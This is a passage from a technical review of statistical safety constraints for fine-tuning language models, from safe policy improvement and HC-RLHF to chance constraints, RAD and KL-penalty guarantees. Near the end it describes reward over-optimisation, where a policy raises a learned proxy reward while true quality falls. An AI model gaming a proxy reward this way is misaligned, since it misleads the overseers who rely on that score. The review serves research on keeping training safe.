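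Choosing the best candidate makes this worse. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that picking the most aggressively optimised policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose 20 checkpoints have each lost two points, and the developer accepts any whose measured loss is below a one-point tolerance. With the batch of 128 prompts and 16 rollouts, each has about a 13% chance of passing. If their errors were independent, at least one would pass 94% of the time. Checkpoints from one run share prompts and stored answers, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 13%.

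*Safin-1.5* (2026), a method for repeated safety training, evaluates every saved checkpoint as a possible update and requires instruction following and compliance with harmless requests to stay within a tolerance of the initial model. Comparing against this fixed reference prevents slow drift but does not make the individual measurements more accurate, so testing enough checkpoints can still turn up one that passes by luck.

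A developer can make each test stricter by using δ/k instead of δ. For 20 checkpoints, this raises the required number of prompts from the 4,060 calculated earlier to about 11,800. It takes less testing to choose a checkpoint on one set of prompts and test only that checkpoint, once, on another set.

### Safe policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, presented an algorithm that uses that separation. The user chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and an error probability δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find a promising policy and the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on its performance. If the bound is at least ρ₋, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The probability that it returns a policy whose performance is below ρ₋ is at most δ.

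Formally, ρ₋ is an absolute threshold. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set it to the estimated performance of the initial policy, which makes it a relative constraint with zero tolerance. But the guarantee treats ρ₋ as exact, so it doesn't cover error in that estimate. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) avoids this problem by bounding the improvement over the baseline directly. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method's error rate stayed at or below the permitted 5%.

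Thomas and colleagues estimated a new policy's performance before using it, based on the old policy's recorded behaviour. They multiplied each recorded outcome by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. On three tasks, including an advertising simulation built from company data, their algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, although they had allowed 5%. Such caution requires more data. On a simulated driving task, the version with the fewest assumptions needed 900 recorded attempts to approve an improvement.

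Reweighting is much harder with long text. If a new model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more probability, the weight on that answer is about 21,000, and a few such answers can dominate the estimate. A developer with an automatic checker can instead sample the new model on test prompts.

Thomas and colleagues also ran the algorithm repeatedly, proposing a new policy each time. Their paper stated that the probability of at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ.

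Another approach restricts what the new policy may do where evidence is scarce. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, an algorithm that trains on a fixed set of recorded experience. If an action appears fewer than N times in a situation, SPIBB copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. It can optimise the other actions' probabilities freely. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy performs no more than ζ below the baseline, where ζ shrinks as N grows. SPIBB needs the baseline policy, whereas the algorithm by Thomas and colleagues needs only a number for the baseline's performance.

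Laroche and colleagues trained policies on 100,000 randomly generated data sets for a small grid-navigation task. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat the baseline on average but quite often produced a disastrous policy. A slightly relaxed version of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs.

That relaxed version has no proof of safety, and the proof for the original requires a very large amount of data. The grid has 25 squares and four actions, and the best policy beats the baseline by 0.2. Even if the data suggest a gain of the full 0.2, the formula requires N to be about 8 million to guarantee no loss with 95% confidence, although the experiments worked well with N = 20. A language model also rarely produces the same partial response twice, so SPIBB would need some measure of similarity in place of exact counts.

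Prinster and colleagues instead use a safe reference policy as a source of calibration data. They cap the ratio of the new policy's probability of giving any response to the reference policy's probability of giving it. They start with a strict cap and loosen it only while the estimated risk, with an allowance for limited data, has stayed acceptable at every setting tried so far. The user sets the acceptable risk as a fixed number, so the standard is absolute even though the method depends on a reference policy.

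### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the separate final test to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, keeps Safe RLHF's limit on the average cost, or harm score, of responses, but first trains the model against a deliberately pessimistic version of it:

average cost + K(δ) · standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

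It then takes m prompts that it kept out of training, samples responses and applies a safety test:

average cost + t · (standard deviation of cost) / √m ≤ τ

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m. If the model passes, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

The probability that the algorithm returns a model whose true average cost is above τ is at most δ. This guarantee assumes that the average of the test costs is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It covers only the average, which can hide failures on particular prompts. A δ of 0.1 also doesn't mean that a model that passes is 90% likely to be safe. If training produced only unsafe models, up to 10% of them could pass, and every model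 the algorithm returned would be unsafe.

The pessimistic limit makes a pass more likely. With 4,000 test prompts, the average cost needs to be only 0.02 standard deviations below τ to pass. Chittepu and colleagues use a much larger margin in training, to allow for small batches and repeated evaluation on the same data. With their scaling factors and a batch of 128 responses, the margin would be about half a standard deviation.

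The main check of the guarantee ran the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 models passed the safety test, and a large separate data set confirmed that all met the limit. This only just supports a failure rate below 10%, since a true rate of 9.5% would produce no failures in 30 runs about 5% of the time. The test also had no unsafe model to reject, so the experiment shows more about the pessimistic training than about the test.

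They then trained Llama 3.2-3B with five limits, using 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test prompts. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7. At −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met the limit and Safe RLHF missed it. They ran each setting only once. HC-RLHF also aimed below each limit, so Safe RLHF might have done as well with a stricter target. In 100 comparisons of harmlessness, GPT-4o mini preferred HC-RLHF's response 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times.

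HC-RLHF sets an absolute limit on average cost, but the limit is hard to interpret because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that make zero the boundary between safe and harmful responses in Safe RLHF. The safety test can show with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but the training data don't establish that zero is that boundary in HC-RLHF.

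The same test could enforce a relative limit. A developer would score the frozen copy's responses to the same 4,000 prompts, subtract those costs from the new model's costs prompt by prompt, and calculate the upper bound from the differences. The subtraction would cancel any arbitrary shift that affects both models' costs on a prompt, along with much of the variation between prompts.

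## Limiting losses on individual prompts and in the worst cases

A test can show with high confidence that a model's average score has not fallen even when the model does much worse on particular prompts. Comparing the policy with the copy prompt by prompt makes the average more precise, but a gain on one prompt still cancels a loss on another. CRT has the same weakness because Wu and colleagues compare the two models' accuracy over a whole batch.

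### Losses that an average conceals

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of open models, such as the one from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points. But in each of five updates, the new model failed 10 to 17 of the 125 or fewer HumanEval programming problems that the old one had solved. Sheng and Lu call these changes from correct to wrong answers negative flips. Each model gave one answer per problem and always chose the most probable next token, so some flips may come from tiny changes in probability.

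A new release differs from the old one by more than a single training run, but reinforcement learning alone can produce similar gains and losses on individual questions. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, the product of a long reinforcement learning run, with the DeepSeek model it started from. They sampled each model at least 1,024 times on each of 3,404 questions and counted a question as solved if any answer was correct. The trained model was more accurate on a single attempt, but while it solved 48 questions that the original had not, it failed to solve 175 that the original had.

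One lucky answer in thousands counts as a success here, so many of the 175 losses may be tiny drops in the chance of success. But random variation would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the imbalance. In another comparison, on part of the LiveBench test, two models each solved 12 questions (24.0%), but only ten of those were the same. A relative constraint with zero tolerance would accept that result.

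### Safe responses that pay for unsafe ones

Limits on average cost, such as the one Dai and colleagues set in Safe RLHF, have the same problem. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

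Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces each cost with its positive part:

maximise average helpfulness − λ · average of max(cost, 0)

In the two-prompt example, the penalised quantity is now 2.5 instead of −2.5, because the safe response counts as zero however safe it is. In practice, RePO uses cost to split each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. The weight λ grows, up to a cap, whenever a batch contains an unsafe response, and it never falls. There is also a KL penalty.

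Peng and colleagues showed the difference by starting with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training to limit the average cost made the model no safer, while training with RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses.

They then trained Llama 3.2-3B with both methods. Their cost model classified 76.7% of responses as safe after Safe RLHF and 91.5% after RePO. RePO's average cost was also much lower, at −12.4 against −6.9, so part of the improvement may come from stronger overall pressure towards safety. With Alpaca-7B, the average costs were closer, at −12.5 for Safe RLHF and −13.9 for RePO, and the safe shares were 90.6% and 96.1%. This is better evidence that using the positive part of the cost helps, although the comparison used the Safe RLHF model released by Dai and colleagues. On a different mix of prompts,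 GPT-4 rated only 51.2% of the Safe RLHF Alpaca model's responses and 72.0% of the RePO model's as safe.

RePO's limit is absolute, and a model may be unable to keep every possible response below it. A relative limit can instead allow the model to do worse than the frozen copy on no more than a few prompts.

### A limit on the share of large losses

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose such a limit for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses and produces no rollouts. The developer supplies a set of safety examples, each with a prompt xᵢ and a desirable response yᵢ, such as a refusal. The loss on an example is the drop in the log-probability of that response:

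lossᵢ = log π_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A loss of 2 nats means the response is now about 14% as probable as it was under the copy. A negative loss means it has become more probable.

Suppose 5% of the examples each lose 2 nats and the rest stay the same. The mean loss is 0.1 nats, so the model passes a limit of 0.1 nats on the mean. Gains on some examples can offset even larger losses on others. If half the examples lost 2 nats and the other half gained 2, the mean loss would be zero.

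Entesari and Fazlyab instead use a chance constraint, which limits how often something may happen:

share of examples with lossᵢ > τ ≤ α

In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 nats and α is 0.05, so at most 5% of examples may lose more than 0.1 nats. This rule limits how many examples have large losses but not how large those losses are. The example above would only just satisfy it, and would still do so if the 5% had each lost 20 nats.

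An optimiser can't use the count directly, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged and so gives no gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp that is never below it:

ramp = max(1 + β · (lossᵢ − τ), 0)

If the average ramp value is at most α, the share of examples with a loss above τ is also at most α. With β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the 1 and the −βτ cancel, so the ramp is ten times the loss, or zero if there is no loss.

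| Loss (nats) | Exact count | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 |

An example that loses 2 nats therefore counts 20 times, so losses of that size on 0.25% of examples use up the whole budget of 0.05. Out of 5,000 safety examples, the exact rule allows 250 such losses, while the ramp allows 12.

With these settings, training again constrains an average, limiting the mean loss to 0.005 nats. Like RePO, it counts every gain as zero, so gains on some examples can't offset losses on others. But it gives no extra weight to severe failures, since 20 examples that lose 0.1 nats each count as much as one that loses 2 nats.

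Entesari and Fazlyab also describe an exponential bound, exp(β · (lossᵢ − τ)), which does penalise severe losses more than proportionally. It would need different settings, because with β = 10 and τ = 0.1 an example with no loss counts as 0.37, so even the frozen copy would exceed the budget of 0.05.

### Correcting the gradient

Let g be the average ramp value minus α, so that a negative g means there is slack. Before each update, the method checks whether the ordinary step for the new task would raise g too far. If not, it takes that step. Otherwise it adds the smallest correction that satisfies the limit:

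direction = −∇L − λ · ∇g, with λ = max(0, (κ · g − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

Here L is the loss on the new task and κ sets how quickly a step may use up slack. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate. To a first approximation, one step may then use all the remaining slack but no more, and must remove any excess at once. For example, if the average ramp value is 0.03, the slack is 0.02. If the ordinary step would raise the average by 0.05, the correction cancels 0.03 of that rise.

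The method calculates λ from scratch at each step, so λ doesn't build up over time as a primal-dual multiplier does. The safety examples require a second pass through the model, which roughly doubles the time per step.

The guarantee that training stays within the limit assumes exact values of g and its gradient, but in the experiments both come from batches of ten safety examples. If 0.25% of the examples had lost 2 nats, a batch of ten would contain one of them only about 2.5% of the time, and the other batches would show no violation. The experiments also use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, so its steps may not satisfy the condition the correction was meant to enforce. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to g to allow for noise.

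### The price in accuracy

Their experiments test whether the method can keep a model safe while it trains on harmful data. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe responses and froze a copy as the reference. They then fine-tuned the model for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half of them from an ordinary task and half of them harmful requests with harmful answers. A classifier then judged the model's responses to 700 new harmful prompts. The results below are for Qwen-3.5-4B with GSM8K as the task. SafeGrad and AsFT are rival defences that modify or penalise updates that conflict with the earlier safety training.

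| | Harmful responses | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| Reference, after safety training | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The method kept the rate of harmful responses within about a point of the reference's, but it gained only 9.7 points of accuracy over the reference, compared with 46.3 for plain fine-tuning. Accuracy ended slightly below its level before the safety training and varied a lot between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

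Entesari and Fazlyab argue that their chance constraint should be compared with methods that also keep harm at the reference's level. By that standard it does best here, because AsFT prevents harm but learns almost nothing. Whether the lost accuracy is acceptable depends on how firm the limit has to be. When only 5% of the training data was harmful, plain fine-tuning reached 66.5% accuracy with 47.0% harmful responses. The chance constraint reached 39.5% accuracy with 38.6% harmful responses, and SafeGrad reached 62.3% with 41.5%. A developer who could tolerate about three more harmful responses in every hundred would get about 23 points more accuracy from SafeGrad.

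The method lost little accuracy on easier tasks. When half the data was harmful, it classified film reviews as positive or negative with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for plain fine-tuning. Its rate of harmful responses was 34.0%, compared with 54.6% for plain fine-tuning. The GSM8K scores are unusually low for a recent model, probably in part because the evaluation stopped each answer at 256 tokens. Some of the large gain from plain fine-tuning may therefore reflect shorter answers rather than better mathematics.

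### What the constraint leaves unmeasured

The rates of 36.0% and 35.0% are averages, so the model could have become harmful on some prompts and safer on others. Entesari and Fazlyab don't report how many safety examples lost more than 0.1 nats. They do show that the worst responses hardly changed with their method. The classifier's harm probability at the 90th percentile was 0.738 for the reference, 0.780 for their method and 0.945 for plain fine-tuning.

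On the film-review task, the share of harmful responses stayed between 30% and 35% for α between 0.01 and 0.2 and τ between 0 and 0.2, with no clear trend in α. A developer therefore doesn't need to tune α carefully, but also can't use it to choose a rate of harmful responses.

More fundamentally, the constraint protects particular texts. A model can refuse a request in new words and register a loss, or keep a stored refusal probable and still give harmful answers to other prompts. In one experiment, Entesari and Fazlyab started from a safer reference, prepared with a different method called Antibody, which gave harmful responses 20.4% of the time. After fine-tuning under the chance constraint, the rate rose to between 34.7% and 37.8%, depending on the task. They acknowledge that log-probability evidently failed to capture all of the reference's extra safety, and note that they had chosen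 τ for the other reference.

They suggest applying a reward model to the model's own responses instead. This would suit reinforcement learning better, but it would make measured losses on individual prompts much noisier, because the log-probability of a stored text can be computed exactly, while accuracy on a prompt must be estimated from a few rollouts. Suppose the policy and the copy both solve a problem half the time, and each answers it 16 times. The policy will appear to have lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy about 30% of the time. On a set of such problems, a rule that only 5% of prompts may lose that much would then reject a policy identical to the copy. Reducing the false alarms to 5% would take about 135 rollouts per problem from each model.

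### Comparing whole distributions: RAD

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which keeps the setting of Safe RLHF but compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's.

The comparison uses quantiles, where Q(q) is the cost that a share q of responses do not exceed. For example, Q(0.9) = 4 means that 90% of responses have a cost of at most 4. If every quantile of the policy's costs is at or below the same quantile of the reference's, the reference's costs have first-order stochastic dominance over the policy's. The policy is then at least as safe as the reference, from the mildest responses to the worst.

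Dominance compares the two sets of costs after sorting, without matching them by prompt. If the reference's costs on prompts A and B are −4 and +4, and the policy's are +4 and −4, the distributions are identical even though the response to A has become much worse. Dominance would limit the worst cases overall, while a chance constraint limits how many individual examples get worse.

Full dominance is a strict condition, and two distributions often satisfy it in neither direction. Chittepu and colleagues therefore measure the gaps between quantiles and require

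average over q of max(Q_ref(q) − Q_policy(q), 0) ≥ κ

Chittepu and colleagues set κ to 10. A primal-dual method maximises helpfulness minus a KL penalty, plus λ times the amount by which this average exceeds κ. At each step, the system samples responses, calculates the quantiles of their costs and measures how much each quantile affects the average. It then gives each response credit for every quantile that its cost does not exceed. To obtain a smooth gradient, they rewrite the average as an optimal transport problem, which involves turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, and add a small smoothing term.

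The trouble is that the constraint adds up only improvements. Take a reference and a policy whose costs each have just two levels, one for the better half of responses and one for the worse half:

| | Better half | Worse half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy | −22 | 12 | −5 |
| Improvement that counts | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The policy meets the limit of 10 exactly, although its worse half has become much more harmful. It would still meet the limit if that half's cost were 100, which would raise the average cost to 39. Lowering the worse half's cost from 12 to 11 would not change the sum either, so improving that half does not help meet the constraint until its cost drops below 2.

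A limit that required the average cost to fall by the same 10 would reject this policy. Any policy that meets that limit also meets RAD's unweighted constraint, because ignoring the quantiles that got worse can only increase the sum, so RAD's constraint is weaker than the one it replaces.

Chittepu and colleagues recognise the gap. They write that their measure "does not by itself certify" dominance, and their guarantee of lower risk applies only "provided reverse violations vanish", meaning that no quantile has become worse. They add that these violations typically approach zero late in training, but they report only the difference between improvements and deteriorations, so a reader can't check. A constraint could address the problem directly by limiting the opposite sum:

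average over q of max(Q_policy(q) − Q_ref(q), 0) ≤ ε

This sum is 5 for the policy in the table. It is zero for the reference itself, so the constraint would always be feasible.

### Weighting the worst responses

RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others. For example, it can count only the worst tenth of responses, which corresponds to conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst tail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that puts CVaR in the objective, maximising the average reward of the worst responses to each prompt. That approach needs no comparison with a reference. With a CVaR weighting in RAD, improvements among mild responses cannot help satisfy the constraint, but an improvement at the 92nd percentile can still offset a deterioration at the 99th.

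Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, three times each, and compared them with Safe RLHF. The reference's average cost was about zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 to match κ. Their cost model judged these shares of responses safe:

| | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Reference | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, all quantiles equal | 92% |
| RAD, only costs near the 90th percentile | 88% |
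| RAD, worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% |
| RAD, four other weightings towards the worst responses | 94–96% |

Equal weighting did no better than Safe RLHF, as the analysis of the constraint would suggest. The CVaR version did better, and its results were consistent across runs, whereas those for equal weighting had a standard deviation of five points. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had lower costs in the worst tenth but a higher average cost, and the reward model rated its responses less helpful.

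The policies did not produce the severe worst cases that the constraint would permit. One likely reason is that making low-cost responses more probable makes high-cost ones less probable, even when the constraint doesn't require it. Safe RLHF also uses a different training algorithm from RAD, so the clearest evidence that emphasising the worst responses helps comes from comparing the RAD versions with each other.

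On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, the advantage was smaller. GPT-4o mini judged the CVaR model less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. It judged RAD with equal weighting less harmful on 38.0% and more harmful on 39.8%.

Focusing on the tail also makes the estimates noisier, because they use fewer responses. In a batch of 128 responses, the worst tenth is about 13 and the worst hundredth is one.

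### Sending prompts back to the old model

A developer who can't prevent every loss in training can keep the old model running and send it the prompts on which the new model is most likely to have become worse. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of prompts. On GSM8K, after the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, choosing the prompts on which the new model was least confident caught 40.0% of negative flips, which are prompts that the old model answered correctly and the new one got wrong. Choosing at random would catch about 10%.

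Sending a prompt back can also lose a correct answer that the new model would have given. Only one of the cases that Sheng and Lu highlight produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, and they picked the signals after seeing the results.

They also tested whether large changes in a model's output probabilities could identify the answers that had gone wrong. For multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, the new model's confidence was usually the best predictor. On harder mathematics and code, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions often improved the prediction, as did a related measure of likelihood. But no signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

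## What a KL penalty guarantees about performance

Sheng and Lu used the KL divergence between two models as a rough warning of lost answers. Using the same divergence as a training penalty gives a guarantee about the training reward, but a much weaker one about accuracy.

### The penalised objective and its solution

For a prompt x, training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

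where E_π[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses and β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert's *Lecture 10* calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference" because it multiplies the copy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. The policy stays close to the copy when β is large and concentrates probability on the responses with the highest reward as β shrinks. A response that the copy would never give keeps a probability of zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the copy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

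To derive the solution, take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · [log π*(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) + log Z(x)]

Substituting this into J makes the log π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer.

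### The guarantee

The frozen copy is itself one of the policies that training could choose. Its divergence from itself is zero, so its objective is just its average reward. The best policy must do at least as well, which means that

E_π*[r] ≥ E_ref[r] + β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref)

At the exact optimum, the policy's average reward is therefore at least the copy's plus β times the policy's KL divergence from the copy, in nats. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves a general version of the identity behind this bound, in which any policy falls short of the best penalised objective by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. For the copy, this shortfall is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π*), which is also the amount by which the optimal policy's average reward exceeds the bound.

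Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, but the inequality also holds for any policy whose penalised objective is at least as high as the copy's. Since training starts from the copy, any net improvement in the objective is enough. For such a policy, the inequality may hold only on average over prompts, while the exact optimum satisfies it on every prompt. Training can also lower the objective. The length-penalised model that Lee and colleagues trained seems to have finished with a slightly lower average reward than it started with.

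If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is the accuracy, so the guarantee amounts to a relative constraint on accuracy with zero tolerance. If the reward also includes a bonus of up to δ for brevity, accuracy can fall by up to δ − β · KL.

The guarantee covers only the reward used in training, on the training prompts. It doesn't apply to new prompts, other tasks or any quality that the reward leaves out. The penalty contributes little to this guarantee, since a policy that maximised the reward without it would also score at least as high as the reference policy. The penalty adds only the requirement that each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy raise the reward by at least β.

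### Losing 17 points of accuracy for 0.09 nats

Suppose the copy can answer a problem in two ways. It gives a long, correct answer 85% of the time and a short, wrong one 15% of the time. The reward is 1 for the short answer and 0 for the long one, and β is 1. The formula multiplies the short answer's probability by e, or about 2.72, and the long answer's by 1:

- Short: 0.15 · 2.72 = 0.41
- Long: 0.85 · 1 = 0.85

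Dividing both by their total gives 32% and 68%, so accuracy has fallen from 85% to 68%. The KL divergence is only 0.09 nats. The guarantee still holds, because the average reward has risen by 0.17, from 0.15 to 0.32.

Other penalty weights give these results:

| β | Accuracy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.7% | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 77.5% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 67.6% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 43.4% | 0.46 |
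| 0.1 | 0.03% | 1.89 |

If the reference model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.15, a policy that always gave that answer would have a KL divergence of only log(1/0.15), or 1.90 nats, from the reference. A larger penalty coefficient β reduces the loss of accuracy, but only by reducing the overall effect of training.

An accuracy constraint limits the loss of accuracy directly. Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty and add a relative constraint as a separate term. The solution has the same form as before, with the reward r replaced by r + λ · g, where g is the quantity to protect. In the example, with β = 1 and g equal to 1 for a correct answer, setting λ to 0.92 holds accuracy at 84%, one point below the copy. It also prevents almost all of the shortening, because the short answer in this example is always wrong.

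### How much accuracy a KL budget can protect

A limit on KL divergence does imply some limit on lost accuracy. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

|Acc(π) − Acc(π_ref)| ≤ √(KL(π ‖ π_ref) / 2)

In the example above, the bound is 22 points and the actual loss was 17. To guarantee a loss of at most one point, a developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.0002 nats. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 points, the largest possible loss, so it provides no guarantee at or above that divergence.

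A sharper bound comes from sorting the responses into correct and wrong ones. Grouping responses can't increase the divergence, so the full KL divergence is at least the divergence between two coins that land heads as often as each model is correct. For a copy with 85% accuracy on a prompt, the two methods guarantee these minimum accuracies:

| KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker's bound | Sharper bound |
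|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| 0.01 | 77.9% | 79.7% |
| 0.1 | 62.6% | 67.1% |
| 0.5 | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |

The two-answer example reaches the sharper bound exactly, so no better general bound is possible. The guarantee is somewhat stronger when the reference model is more accurate. If the reference model is right 99% of the time, a policy 2 nats away from it must still be right about 42% of the time.

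These budgets apply to whole responses, and the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.002 nats per token, a 1,000-token response uses 2 nats.

A KL budget tight enough to protect accuracy would also prevent most useful training. Suppose the reference copy finishes in under 1,000 tokens on 1% of its attempts. By the same grouping argument, a policy that always does so must have a KL divergence from the copy of at least log 100, or 4.6 nats. A developer who wants responses that short has to allow so much divergence that the budget gives accuracy almost no protection.

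Equal accuracy also places no limit on the divergence. Suppose a solution contains 20 places where the copy gives two equally good wordings probability 1/2 each. A policy that always uses the first wording solves exactly the same problems, but its divergence from the copy is 20 · log 2, or 13.9 nats. If the policy uses a wording that the copy would never produce, the divergence is infinite.

### Better than the reference, but still preferring the worse answer

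Dividing the solution's probabilities for two responses, a and b, removes Z(x) and gives their odds:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp(Δr / β), where Δr = r(a) − r(b)

Suppose a is the better answer but the copy gives it odds of 1:50. If Δr/β is 2, training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, raising them to roughly 7:50. The policy has improved on the copy but still gives the worse answer about seven times as often. It would favor a only if Δr/β exceeded log 50, or about 3.9.

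Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build on this formula. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Its inventors solved the formula for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each comparison the loss

−log σ(β · (δ_π − δ_ref))

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO has the same objective as KL-penalised reinforcement learning only if the optimal policy prefers the better response in every pair. This requires δ_ref > −Δr/β, where δ_ref is the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one under the reference policy, Δr is the difference in their rewards, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, they found that 45.5% of pairs violated this condition.

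The odds formula is sound, but their equivalence theorem is doubtful because the two halves of its proof make different assumptions about the labels. The first half assumes that annotators sometimes choose the lower-reward response, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. DPO's best solution then matches the reinforcement learning one whether or not the condition holds. The second half assumes that annotators always choose the same response from a pair. DPO then keeps raising that response's odds without limit, again whether or not the condition holds. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that the substitution behind DPO works even when the optimal policy prefers the worse response.

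The 45.5% figure also needs careful interpretation. The average Δr/β was only 0.20, while the copy's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69. A spread that large probably reflects differences in length and wording more than in quality, since longer texts usually have lower probabilities. About half of the pairs would fail the condition even if the copy's log-odds were unrelated to human preferences.

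Their experiments give more direct evidence that the copy matters. They made the starting model worse by training it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the result as the reference. They compared DPO with their own method, CPO, which adds a margin to the loss so that the preferred response has to gain more ground. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational ability, these were the win rates after correcting for length:

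| Data used to damage the copy | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

With an undamaged copy and a different judge model, the gap was much smaller, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO.

### Over-optimising a flawed reward

When the reward is a learned model of human preferences, the KL guarantee covers only the model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far that score can diverge from the quality it is meant to represent. Human ratings were too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

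The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score from reinforcement learning closely followed

gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. For this method, the gain was d · (a − b · d), with different coefficients. They chose this form using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

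"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used no KL penalty in most of its runs. In the runs that tested the penalty, the gold score, which stands in for true quality, depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty's weight. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, so its effect on the gold score resembled stopping the run early. At a given divergence, it also widened the gap between the gold score and the proxy score that the policy was trained to maximize. This result may be sensitive to training settings, according to the paper.

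Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so no single KL budget suits every method. They point out that some changes raise the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly.

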